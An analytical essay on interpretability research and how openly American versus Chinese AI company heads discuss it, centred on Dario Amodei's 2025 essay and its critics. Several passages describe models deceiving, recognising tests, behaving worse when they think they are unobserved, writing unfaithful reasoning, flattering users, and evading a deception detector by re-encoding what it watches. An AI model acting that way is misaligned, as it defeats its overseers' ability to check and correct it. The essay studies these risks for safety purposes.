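# Interpretability as a public talking point of American AI chief executives, and its rarity among Chinese company heads

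## Interpretability and the executives compared

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal workings and not only its outputs. The heads of several American AI companies discuss it publicly, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has championed it since April 2025. The heads of Chinese AI companies seem to hardly mention it, although Chinese universities and laboratories work on it.

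### Why developers cannot read their own models

In ordinary software, every behaviour comes from something a person wrote. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei gives the example of a food-delivery app that has an option to tip the driver because a programmer added it.

A language model is made differently. Engineers write code that fixes its architecture (the arrangement of its artificial neurons and the arithmetic that connects them), choose the text it will learn from, and set up a training procedure. The procedure compares the model's prediction of each next word with the word that actually follows, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to improve the predictions. Nobody writes a rule for naming the capital of Texas. The mechanism that produces the right answer forms in the parameters during training because it improves the predictions. Amodei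 likens this to growing a plant, where the gardener picks the species and the trellis but cannot predict the exact shape. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used the same image in September 2026, telling Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that developers are "sort of growing" their models.

The common term "black box" is not quite accurate for such a model. *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Interpretability in Machine Learning*, a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that researchers understand the model's mathematical operations and can look up any parameter. They don't know how those numbers relate to the concepts people care about, such as whatever leads an image model to label a cat as a dog.

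White-box methods read a model's internal activity, while black-box methods read only its outputs and written reasoning. Anyone who can talk to a model can do black-box testing, but white-box work needs the model's parameters, so outsiders can do it only where a company releases them for download, a practice known as open weights. Amodei argues for looking inside because outward behaviour is poor evidence when testing for deception, much as asking a man whether he is a terrorist is a poor way to find out. The problem is most acute in an alignment audit, an investigation of whether a model has goals or habits its developer did not intend.

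### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In his essay, Amodei introduces the field's methods by asking what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. The question comes from an experiment in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model completed it with "Austin". The correct answer does not show how the model reached it. The model could have memorised a similar sentence from its training text, or gone from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

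Deciding between these requires finding "Texas" inside the model. Researchers who studied image models between 2014 and 2020 found single neurons that represented recognizable concepts, including a car detector that drew on wheel detectors lower in the picture. Looking for such neurons in language models mostly failed. Amodei recounts that some neurons made sense, but the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. The accepted explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept gets a combination of neurons and the combinations overlap.

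A little notation makes this exact. Suppose a layer of the model has n neurons, so that its activity at one moment is a list of n numbers, x. Under superposition,

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ, with m greater than n.

Each d is a fixed pattern across the neurons that corresponds to one concept, and each a measures how strongly that concept is present. A pattern is called a feature if a person can recognise its concept. At most n patterns can be at right angles to one another in n dimensions, so if m is larger than n, some must interfere. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), the arrangement still works only if the features are sparse, with nearly all of the a's at zero at any moment. That is plausible for language, since a sentence about Dallas is rarely also about enzymes or sonnets.

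A sparse autoencoder, which uses the same fact in reverse, is a small network that takes in x, expands it into a much longer list of numbers, and rebuilds x from that list. Its training penalises both errors in the rebuilt copy and activity in the long list. The second penalty pushes most entries to zero, and those that stay active often match something recognisable. Researchers label each one by reading the text that activates it, or have another AI model do the reading. Anthropic found over 30 million features in its Claude 3 Sonnet model this way, but Amodei thinks that even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that a sparse autoencoder may also scatter one concept over several features or merge several concepts into one.

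Identifying a model's features does not show how they act on each other. A circuit is a group of connected features that together carry out a step of the model's processing. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to identify such parts and how they combine to produce behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues studied the Dallas sentence by building a stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku out of 30 million features, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder, and tracing which features influenced which. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and "Texas" and "capital" features together then activated features that push the model towards the word "Austin". Alongside this two-step route, the model also used a shortcut straight to the answer, which Amodei's shorter account leaves out.

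All of that describes the stand-in, so the researchers then intervened in the real model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it produced words that were not capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a parallel sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only been reciting a memorised sentence, the swap should not have changed its answer.

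The experiment is good, but it is a favourable case. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding a circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words.

### Explainability, and a Chinese word for both

Explainability is the broader aim of giving people reasons for an AI system's decision, with or without looking inside the system. A bank that tells an applicant "your income was too low" has given an explanation, which it may have found by varying the inputs and watching the result. *Transparent AI* (2025) distinguishes interpretability, which concerns how the model functions internally, from explainability, which concerns why it made a particular decision.

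Usage is looser than that. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 of 15 practitioners and academics took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some researchers distinguish the terms while others use them interchangeably. NIST, the US standards institute, nearly reverses them. According to JD Supra's *New NIST AI framework offers guidance on risk management and governance*, NIST's risk framework uses "explainable" for a system's mechanisms and "interpretable" for its outputs in light of its purpose.

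Chinese uses one word, *kejieshixing* (可解释性), for both "interpretability" and "explainability". The translator of a scholars' draft law by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, rendered its root as "explainable" and noted that "interpretable" would also work. Chinese researchers vary in which term they use in their English titles. *Current Research Status of Explainability in Artificial Intelligence* (He and Cai, 2024), which is about medicine, uses "explainability". *Interpretability Risks of AI Models in Digital Finance Scenarios* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses "interpretability", though it is concerned with regulation, financial stability and public trust, which most English-speaking specialists would discuss under "explainability". Official language covers both meanings. The *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024),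 from the Chinese national standards committee TC260, calls for clear explanation of a system's "internal structure" and "output results" under the heading of explainability.

Searching for the word is therefore a poor way to compare the executives. A Chinese executive who says *kejieshixing* may mean the circuits inside a model, or may mean that a hospital will want reasons for a diagnosis. The remark counts as being about interpretability only if the surrounding sentences concern the inside of the model, and the same test has to apply to Americans.

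### Reading what a model writes about itself

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is another output and may not match the model's internal processing, though it is easy to mistake for a view of that processing.

Anthropic gives a simple example of a model's account of itself being wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the sum and the other computing its last digit. When the model was asked how it got 95, its answer described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

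Researchers test a model's written reasoning more systematically by adding a hint to a question and, when the hint changes the answer, checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites mention rates of about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. Rates for later models vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models, eight of them from Chinese companies, and found rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rates also depend partly on the scoring method. In Young's study, three methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

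Researchers dispute what a missing hint proves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning is a compressed account, so an unmentioned hint may show that the text is incomplete rather than false. This objection to the harsher readings of the hint tests seems fair. Barez and colleagues do not demand that the text record every internal step either, and they favour keeping it for monitoring. But readers cannot tell from the text alone whether the omitted factor was the one that mattered, so somebody has to check by other means.

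The distinction matters for the comparison because DeepSeek shows users its models' reasoning. A company head in either country who praises readable reasoning is praising a black-box form of transparency, which is a different subject from the Dallas experiment.

### The people compared

The main American figures are Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The secondary figures are Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI. "American" refers to the companies. Hassabis is British and works in London, but he runs Google's AI research lab, as *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?* (Robinson, 2026) notes. He would be hard to account for if national culture explained the contrast.

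The Chinese executives include the heads of four younger firms: Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), Zhang Peng of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and Yan Junjie of MiniMax. They also include the heads of large technology groups that build their own models: Eddie Wu of Alibaba, Robin Li of Baidu, Pony Ma of Tencent and Liang Rubo of ByteDance.

Statements by a company's researchers, or on its research blog, are evidence about the company. They do not count as statements by its head.

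### Grading statements and silences

Simply counting mentions would equate an executive who writes an essay on interpretability with one who politely answers a question about it, so this comparison uses four grades.

A statement is *prepared* if the executive raises interpretability unprompted in an essay, a written speech or another text composed in advance. This is the best evidence that the subject is a priority for the executive, who chose it and had time to drop it. A statement is *volunteered* if the executive brings up interpretability in conversation when asked about something else. It is *answered* if an interviewer asked about interpretability first, in which case it shows what the executive thinks but little about how much the subject matters to him. The grade is *absent* if a full text or transcript exists and interpretability does not come up.

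In September 2026, Altman wrote of AI that "no one fully understands the consequences of this", and Axios quoted the line in an article about interpretability. The line is about AI's effects on the world, not how models work inside, so on its own it is graded "absent" for interpretability.

Absence is the hardest grade to use, and the claim about Chinese executives rests mostly on it. Silence is informative only to the extent that the person would probably have spoken if he cared. Suppose an executive who does care about interpretability has a chance p of raising it in any one appearance. If appearances are independent, the chance that he never raises it in n of them is

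(1 − p)ⁿ.

If an executive had a 10% chance of mentioning interpretability in any given interview, a figure chosen only for illustration, there would be a 59% chance that he never mentioned it in five interviews. Silence across five interviews is therefore almost no evidence about his interest. Over thirty interviews the chance falls to about 4%, and silence begins to suggest a lack of interest in talking about it. Amodei publishes long essays and gives long interviews, while Liang Wenfeng has given very few interviews, so their public records could easily differ greatly even if they were equally concerned about interpretability.

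The value of p depends on the audience. On an investor call, where analysts ask about revenue and chips, p might be 1% even for an enthusiast, and the chance of thirty calls with no mention of interpretability would be about 74%. A fair comparison therefore uses similar occasions, such as Alibaba's investor calls and Microsoft's, or a founder's long interview in Beijing and one in San Francisco. Interviewers also matter, because an executive can't answer a question about the inside of models if the host never asks one.

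The record is also incomplete. Chinese interviews often circulate as edited write-ups, and an editor may cut a technical aside. A speaker may also talk about the "black box" (*heixiang*, 黑箱) instead of using the word "interpretability", so a search for that word will miss the remark. Even a long, well-documented silence is evidence only of what an executive chooses to say in public, since he may care about interpretability in private or fund a research team he never talks about.

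## Amodei's 2025 essay and its goal for 2027

Amodei published *The Urgency of Interpretability* on his own website on 24 April 2025. It is a prepared statement in the sense defined above, and a careful one, with several thousand words and eleven footnotes. He thanks four named people for comments on drafts, including Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who pioneered mechanistic interpretability. The 2027 goal comes from this essay, so what Anthropic can later claim to have achieved depends on the essay's exact wording.

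### From opacity to urgency

Amodei starts from the fact that models are grown in training instead of built to a written design, which makes them opaque. He thinks many of the risks people associate with AI come from this opacity, and he discusses deception, misuse and error.

Training might unintentionally produce a model that deceives people or seeks power. Developers who don't understand how a model works inside cannot predict such behaviour or rule it out, and they also have trouble finding evidence of it. In April 2025 Amodei knew of many experiments in which models lied under somewhat artificial training, but of no solid evidence that a model in ordinary use had a general intent to deceive for the sake of power. Nobody could catch a model "red-handed" thinking such thoughts. That left theoretical arguments, which some people find compelling and others laughable, and he sympathises with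 both reactions. His point about hidden evidence is fair, but it supports neither side. If opacity would hide scheming, then the failure to find any is weak evidence that models are safe and no evidence that they are dangerous.

Amodei's example of misuse is a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. A company can filter its model's output, but there are a huge number of possible jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its restrictions), and the company learns that one exists only when somebody finds it. If developers could see inside a model, he suggests, they might block jailbreaks systematically and list the dangerous knowledge the model contains.

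Amodei argues that companies keep AI out of some financial and safety-critical work because they cannot put limits on its mistakes. The law requires mortgage lending decisions to be explainable, so opacity is a legal barrier to using AI there. The mortgage case is the weakest of his examples, since explainability alone might satisfy that law.

White-box methods would be unnecessary here if testing from the outside were enough. Outside testing for misuse and error is incomplete because testers cannot try every prompt. Deception is harder to test for because the model may be working against the tester. Amodei adds that behavioural evidence still has some value in that case, and Anthropic gathers it. Deception is therefore the main support for the claim that interpretability can do something other methods cannot.

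He then argues that it has become feasible to look inside neural networks, which were conventionally considered inscrutable for decades. As evidence, he cites the features and circuits that researchers had found by 2025. Researchers could also change a model's behavior by adjusting its features. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, the model kept bringing up the bridge, even in unrelated conversations.

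Amodei concedes that a catalogue of a model's concepts does not by itself make anyone safer. To show that interpretability can have practical use, he describes an exercise in which a "red team" planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" tried to find it. Multiple blue teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. He doesn't say whether any team would have failed without the tools, though his argument depends on this.

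Amodei's last step is about timing. He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant" of how such systems work. He therefore saw interpretability as in a race with model intelligence and argued that people should speed it up. He added that the race is not all-or-nothing, because each advance lets researchers diagnose somewhat more. This concession strengthens his argument, because a reader who doubts that anyone will ever fully understand a model can still accept that more research is worth funding.

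### The goal and the forecast

Amodei states the goal in half a sentence, in a passage urging researchers to join the field. He writes that Anthropic is "doubling down" and aims to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The second phrase is also in quotation marks in the original, and none of the essay's eleven footnotes defines it.

A few paragraphs earlier, Amodei makes a forecast that is separate from the goal. He thinks researchers could realistically turn interpretability into a dependable diagnostic tool that works on the most capable models too, which he calls an "MRI for AI". On the field's current trajectory, he would "bet strongly" that it would get there within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035.

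The goal is Anthropic's, and a company may adopt a target it expects to miss, whereas the forecast is Amodei's own judgement about a whole field. If the two phrases meant the same thing, Anthropic would be aiming to finish at least two years before the earliest date its chief executive was willing to bet on. A more natural reading is that the goal is less demanding, a detector that catches most faults in the models of 2027, and that the MRI is a later and better instrument. But the essay does not settle this, and a reader could fairly take the goal as an ambitious date for the MRI itself.

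News coverage added to the confusion. Gülen (2025) accurately reports the goal as detecting most model problems, but the headline, *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, suggests much more. Anthropic could meet its goal without understanding most of what happens inside its models.

### What the goal leaves undefined

"By 2027" could mean by 1 January 2027 or by the end of that year. That extra year matters in such a young field. Amodei notes that a year before he wrote the essay, nobody could trace a model's thoughts or identify millions of concepts inside it.

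Amodei's essay does not specify how often a detector could miss a real problem or raise a false alarm and still count as working "reliably." It also does not specify whether the detector must work immediately on a newly trained model, as a company deciding whether to release a model next week would need, or only after researchers have spent months adapting their tools to it.

Nobody can tell whether a tool has found "most" of the problems in a commercial model, because nobody has a full list of them. Researchers can calculate a fraction only where they planted the problems themselves, as in the red-team exercise, and planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that arise on their own. The word "most" also doesn't account for severity. If a model has nine harmless quirks and a disposition to deceive its developers, a tool that finds only the quirks has detected most of the problems but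 missed the kind that motivated the essay.

The essay comes closest to defining "problems" when it describes the long-run "brain scan", a checkup that would have a high probability of finding tendencies to lie or deceive, power-seeking, weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit, and the model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses. These differ widely in how hard they are to detect. Ordinary tests reveal weak arithmetic, but a hidden intention may not appear in the outputs until it is too late. A generous scorer could count both as "model problems" and judge that "most" had been detected when the ones found were mainly the easy ones.

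An alignment audit may combine interviews with the model, a search of its training data and a look at its features. If the team finds the flaw, it is unclear whether the detection counts as a success for interpretability. Under a strict test, it would count only if the team finds the flaw with interpretability tools and fails to find it without them.

Anthropic's later targets are more precise and much more modest. *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026), an archive of targets the company has completed or dropped, includes one from February 2026 with a deadline of 1 October. It required Anthropic's audits to use interpretability in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". A single finding that behavioural tests had missed could arguably meet this target. Anthropic still had only "moderate confidence" in the interpretability parts, compared with high confidence in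 the rest, partly because applying the techniques to a new frontier model might take longer than the time before release. It retired the target on 19 October 2026, reporting that all its recent system cards (the documents it publishes about each model) include interpretability evidence. Anthropic had not yet set a new alignment target in its roadmap of that date (Anthropic, 2026).

On its interpretability team's page, Anthropic now says it wants to explain its models' behaviour and use that understanding to find problems that are hard to see from outside. It gives no date and no proportion of problems to be found. None of these documents repeats or withdraws the 2027 goal.

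### Why a scan must stay out of training

Footnote 8 contains the essay's most technical argument, which compares interpretability to a test set. In machine learning, a test set is data that engineers hold back from training and use to measure the model. It works because the model has had no chance to adapt to it. If engineers train the model on the test questions, its score will rise but will no longer measure its ability on new ones.

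Amodei compares the usual alignment techniques, such as rewarding answers that people prefer, to a training set. They push a model towards appearing aligned, which it can do without being aligned. He argues that interpretability should serve as the test set, an independent check uncontaminated by training.

For an example of contamination, suppose researchers find a feature that becomes active when a model is deceiving someone, and an engineer adds a training penalty whenever the feature is active. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the penalty. The penalty falls equally whether the model stops deceiving or keeps deceiving but represents the deception in another pattern that the researchers are not watching. The feature is inactive in both cases, so the researchers cannot tell from it whether the model still deceives.

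He concludes from this that developers should be very hesitant to train directly on features or circuits in production models. They should also avoid using the scan too often during one production run, even just to decide what to change next, because each use leaks a little information about the test into the training.

Some arithmetic shows why the second rule matters. Suppose a scan misses a deceptive model 5% of the time. A developer scans a model, gets a warning, retrains it and scans again, and keeps going until a version passes. If every version is in fact deceptive and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of k versions passes is

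1 − 0.95ᵏ.

The chance of at least one miss is 5% for a single version but 64% for twenty. The scanner is no less accurate, but the developer has kept trying versions until it missed one.

Amodei's medical analogy in the same passage involves the repeated use that the footnote warns against. He imagines a doctor who takes an MRI to diagnose a disease, prescribes a drug, and takes another MRI to see whether the treatment is working. The doctor can rely on repeated scans because a tumour does not usually change in response to being scanned, whereas a model changes in response to whatever its developers select for. Surgeons and pathologists can also confirm what a shadow on a scan was, but developers can seldom confirm a model's intentions in a similar way.

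The rule would also be hard to keep, because a company that can see a fault inside its model will want to train it away. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, the head of Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools, agrees with Amodei about the race but looks forward to using the tools for richer control over training. Engineers who do that will still have a valid test only if they keep some of the internal measurements out of training.

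### Research, disclosure and chip controls

The first of Amodei's three requests is for more people to work on interpretability. He asks Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into it. He argues that academics can do much of the work without enormous computing power, and that neuroscientists should find it easier to collect data from artificial networks than from brains. In a footnote, he complains that the field meets "cultural resistance" in universities, citing reports that a major conference had rejected a popular workshop on flimsy grounds.

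In the same passage he states a business motive. He writes that Anthropic will try to apply interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that pay for explanations of decisions, and that competitors who dislike this should invest more in interpretability too. This candour is unusual, and it makes the essay partly an advertisement, but that doesn't make the argument wrong, since a company can profit from a technique that also makes models safer. How much weight to give the motive is left to the comparison with other executives.

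His second request is for light rules. He opposes any law requiring companies to scan their models, because the practice is too undeveloped for legislators to know what to require. He wants companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release, so that they can learn from one another and the public can see which companies are behaving responsibly. Anthropic has since gone further on regulation in general. In a mid-2026 version of its roadmap, it describes disclosure rules as a starting point and proposes a "regulatory ladder" under which external testing and government oversight increase with a model's capabilities.

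The third request is for export controls on advanced chips to China. Amodei had long supported them because he believes democracies must stay ahead of autocracies in AI, and the essay adds another reason. If the United States and its allies have a clear lead, he argues, they can use part of it to put interpretability on a firmer footing before building the most powerful systems, and still build them first. Without controls, he expects the US and China to reach powerful AI at the same time, and he thinks neither side could then risk slowing down. He estimates that well-enforced controls could give a lead of one or two years.

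If the "country of geniuses" arrived in 2027 and the democracies used all of a two-year lead, they would have until 2029, a year before the earliest date Amodei forecasts for the MRI. The controls would therefore provide enough time only if extra research also brought the MRI forward, or if powerful AI arrived after 2027. He could answer that both are plausible, since his forecast for the MRI assumed the field's existing pace and he said powerful AI could arrive "as soon as" 2027.

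A more serious difficulty is in footnote 11, where Amodei admits to being "quite skeptical" that companies would slow down to address risk, even within democratic countries. He thinks AI is worth too much money, and compares resisting the market to stopping a freight train with a toe. He thinks truly compelling evidence of danger would make a slowdown barely possible, and that interpretability is the likeliest source of such evidence. The lead is therefore meant to give interpretability time to mature, but companies won't slow down to use that time until interpretability has produced something alarming. An immature tool might still do so, by detecting dangerous behavior in one model long before anyone could certify that another was safe. But chip controls alone don't secure more time for safety work, because the leading companies may use their margin to build faster.

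Anthropic has since become more willing to discuss slowing down. In October 2026, it committed to publishing, by 15 January 2027, either a policy framework for targeting the pace of AI development or its reasons for deciding against one.

The third request matters for the comparison with China because it means the best-known statement on interpretability by any company head is also an argument for restricting Chinese companies' access to chips.

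### Nanda's objection, and his correction

Amodei's critics include Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind and did much to popularise the field. Ten days after the essay, he published *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) in a personal capacity. He argues that neither interpretability nor any other current research will yield highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, and suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for "highly reliable".

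Nanda's post originally criticized the claim that interpretability is "the only reliable path forward" for detecting deception in advanced AI, and cited Amodei's essay as an example of that argument. Nanda then corrected this, writing that on a closer reading the claim was stronger than anything the essay explicitly states. The correction was right. Amodei says in footnote 10 that he does not mean to imply interpretability is the only tool for reducing risk, and Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* had already listed mechanistic interpretability as one of several directions the company was pursuing. Nanda kept the rest of his argument but directed it at the weaker claim that interpretability is a realistic path to high reliability, which Amodei does make in his forecast of the MRI.

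Nanda accepts that a deceptive model can fake its outputs, but objects that people hold black-box methods to a standard that interpretability does not meet either. Researchers' tools miss things and introduce errors. Researchers also have no independent record of what a model is computing to check an explanation against. Alongside tidy mechanisms, models seem to contain many half-learned rules and special cases. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that researchers cannot read them with a particular tool.

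His strongest point concerns proving a negative. Finding a deception circuit would be informative, but failing to find one may mean only that the researchers missed it. Suppose there is a 10% chance beforehand that a model is deceptive, and a scan that never raises false alarms comes back clean. If the scan misses deceptive models with probability m, the chance that this one is deceptive is now

0.1m / (0.1m + 0.9).

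If the scan misses 1% of deceptive models (m = 1%), a model with a clean scan has about a 0.1% chance of being deceptive. If the scan misses 50%, the chance is about 5%, half what it was before the scan. How reassuring a clean scan is therefore depends on m, which researchers can estimate only from models they already know to be deceptive.

The best reply appeared in the discussion under the post. Nanda was encouraged that simple black-box methods, such as asking a model whether it has hidden goals, had worked surprisingly well in experiments. One commenter pointed out that the models in those experiments had not gone through the heavy fine-tuning a commercial chatbot receives. A company trains its chatbot's outputs to sound friendly and harmless, so they may become a poor guide to the model's goals while the internal activity, which nobody trains directly, stays more faithful. Nanda agreed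 in principle and said he had looked for black-box techniques that might survive this pressure. The commenter's argument holds only for developers who follow footnote 8, because training on the internals removes the advantage of looking there.

Another commenter proposed a way around the problem of proving a negative. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, where any deception would have to be. Nanda doubted that current methods could separate the two so cleanly, because a feature may represent more than its label suggests, and he questioned whether anyone could reach 99.9%. A third participant estimated that the best existing explanations account for 20 to 50% of the small parts of models they try to explain.

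Probes are simple classifiers that use a model's activity to detect signs of one property. Nanda said he would be shocked if they exceeded 99% confidence on unfamiliar situations in new generations of models. He values them as a first layer of monitoring that takes little compute, backed by checks that take more. He also attaches a large caveat to his whole forecast, because he doesn't feel able to predict what large numbers of AI systems doing interpretability research might achieve.

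The objection weakens the MRI forecast more than the 2027 goal. A tool that detects "most" problems may miss some, but it would clearly fit among the several imperfect defences Nanda prefers. He does, however, rule out treating a clean result as proof of safety.

### The case against the mechanistic method

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott make a more sweeping attack in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in AI Frontiers on 15 May 2025. They think mechanistic interpretability is the wrong way to study a model and that people should plan on it failing.

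Their theoretical argument is that models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and the behaviour of the whole does not reduce to the parts. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by following molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. Compression is also a problem, because the parameters of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a paragraph. If a paragraph were enough, the model would not need to be so large. An explanation that keeps only the main patterns will omit rare cases, where dangerous failures often occur.

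Hendrycks and Hiscott back this with a series of disappointing results, and describe the returns of interpretability research as a whole as "roughly nonexistent". Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision. In a 2020 study, they hardly changed when researchers set whole layers of the model to random values, so they could not have been showing what the model had learned. In 2021 researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when they switched to another set of sentences. A Google DeepMind team spent months in 2023 trying to explain one behaviour of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and its explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025 Google DeepMind lowered the priority of its work on sparse autoencoders, which had done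 worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

Goodfire has a good answer to the argument from complexity. Biologists, it points out, have made great progress on complex systems with imperfect measurements, while interpretability researchers can read every number in a model and repeat an experiment as often as they like. It also estimates that fewer than 150 people worldwide research interpretability full-time, which makes the field's limited results less surprising. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, similarly argues that people who built a closed, deterministic system should be at least as ambitious as biologists.

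An auditor needs an answer to a particular question, such as whether the model believes it is being tested, rather than a compression of the whole model into a paragraph. The catalogue of features supporting that answer can be as large as a computer can search. Amodei already relies on AI to label features for this reason, but this shifts some of the difficulty to the labelling system, which may be wrong. *Interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable* describes the problem in natural language autoencoders, newer tools that turn a model's internal activity into ordinary text but are themselves black boxes and sometimes produce made-up claims.

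The objection based on the field's record is harder to answer. The cases that Hendrycks and Hiscott list leave out the work that had made Amodei optimistic, the circuit tracing behind the Dallas experiment. But when Anthropic announced those results in March 2025, it called interpretability one of its "highest-risk, highest-reward investments", which does not express strong confidence in success. And Potts, who defends the field on nearly every other count, concedes that by August 2025 it had no clear success in safety. Potts's example is a spring 2025 update that made ChatGPT extravagantly flattering. People noticed the fault from the chatbot's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and instructions, with no sign that anyone had found a circuit. Goodfire uses the same episode to argue that companies need better internal tools. Both are right, because the episode can show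 that such tools are needed without showing that anyone has built them.

Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models, but they favour representation engineering, which works with broad patterns of activity across many neurons and aims to strengthen or suppress properties such as honesty. Hendrycks has an interest in the approach because his own group has developed it. It also counts as interpretability under the definition used for this comparison, because it involves reading a model's internal activity. Amodei's history of the field is almost entirely about the mechanistic branch, but the 2027 goal is worded only as "interpretability", so Anthropic could meet it with the methods these critics recommend.

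They end by observing that a real MRI scan can show blood flow and the brain regions involved in a task but cannot follow a thought from neuron to neuron, so the analogy fits their approach better than it fits circuits. Fortune (2025) had already likened Anthropic's circuit-tracing tool to the fMRI scans neuroscientists use on human brains. Amodei describes something more powerful than a real scan, an MRI precise enough to "fully reveal" a model's inner workings. A coarse scan might still be enough to detect problems, just as a doctor can find a tumour without knowing what the patient is thinking. Whether it could do so "reliably" depends on whether it could also find a rare and well-hidden intention.

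## Later and other statements by American company heads

Interpretability was Amodei's whole subject in April 2025, but it takes up much less room in the four more long essays he published in 2026. In January he made it one of four defences against models that go wrong, in June he left it out, and in the autumn he called it one good use of extra time. The other American company heads have mostly discussed it briefly or when an interviewer raised it, and some seem not to have discussed it at all.

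### One defence among four

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, Amodei sorts the dangers of powerful AI into five kinds and proposes remedies. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei discusses interpretability under "autonomy risks", the danger that AI systems act against people in pursuit of their own aims.

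He considers the objection that every company tests its models before release and should catch a bad one then. He replies that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised during some of Anthropic's evaluations that it was in a test. He adds that when Anthropic's interpretability team directly changed a test model's beliefs so that it thought nobody was evaluating it, the model became more misaligned.

The experiment with the altered belief is the best argument for white-box methods in Amodei's 2026 essays. A model in a behavioural test may know it is being tested, and even if testers make the scenario more realistic, they can't be sure the model was fooled. Changing the belief directly gets closer to measuring how the model acts when it thinks nobody is checking. Amodei does not mention a control, which the result needs because interfering with a model's activity might make it behave worse whichever belief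 the researchers meant to change.

Amodei's preferred defence is training. Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution", a document that describes the values and character the company wants it to have. Amodei is fairly optimistic that the training will hold up in new situations, but he says there is no way to know for sure. Because the risks are to humanity, he wants several independent safeguards: looking inside the model, monitoring models in use and publishing the problems found, and coordination across the industry, backed by law.

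In his account, interpretability adds the ability "in principle" to work out what a model would do in a situation nobody can stage, and to tell whether it is saying something it believes to be false. He compares this to opening a watch that is ticking normally and finding the weak part that will fail next month. The comparison makes the field look more capable than it is, because nobody designed a model's circuits, so an auditor, unlike a watchmaker, has no design to check them against.

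Amodei also reports some progress since the 2025 essay, in which his example of practical use was an exercise with planted flaws. By January 2026, Anthropic had begun using mechanistic interpretability in audits of new models before release, looking for signs of deception, scheming, power-seeking, or a tendency to behave differently under evaluation.

His discussion of interpretability does not mention the 2027 goal. The dated target in his list of defences concerns the constitution instead. He calls it feasible, during 2026, to train Claude so that it "almost never goes against the spirit of its constitution". This target is about training a model to be good, whereas the 2027 goal, set in 2025, was about detecting bad models. Interpretability's role is now to check whether the training worked.

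In January he described constitutional training and interpretability as most powerful together, in a "back-and-forth process" of improving the training and then testing for problems. Nine months earlier, in the 2025 essay, he had warned that every use of the scan to guide training leaks a little of the test to the model. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic repeats the process only a few times or keeps some measurements out of training, but he gave neither limit in the January passage.

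### A policy essay without it

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Amodei published in June 2026, mentions neither interpretability nor the 2027 goal, so its grade is "absent". The omission is somewhat informative here because Amodei also made requests of governments in the 2025 essay, and interpretability was the reason for all of them.

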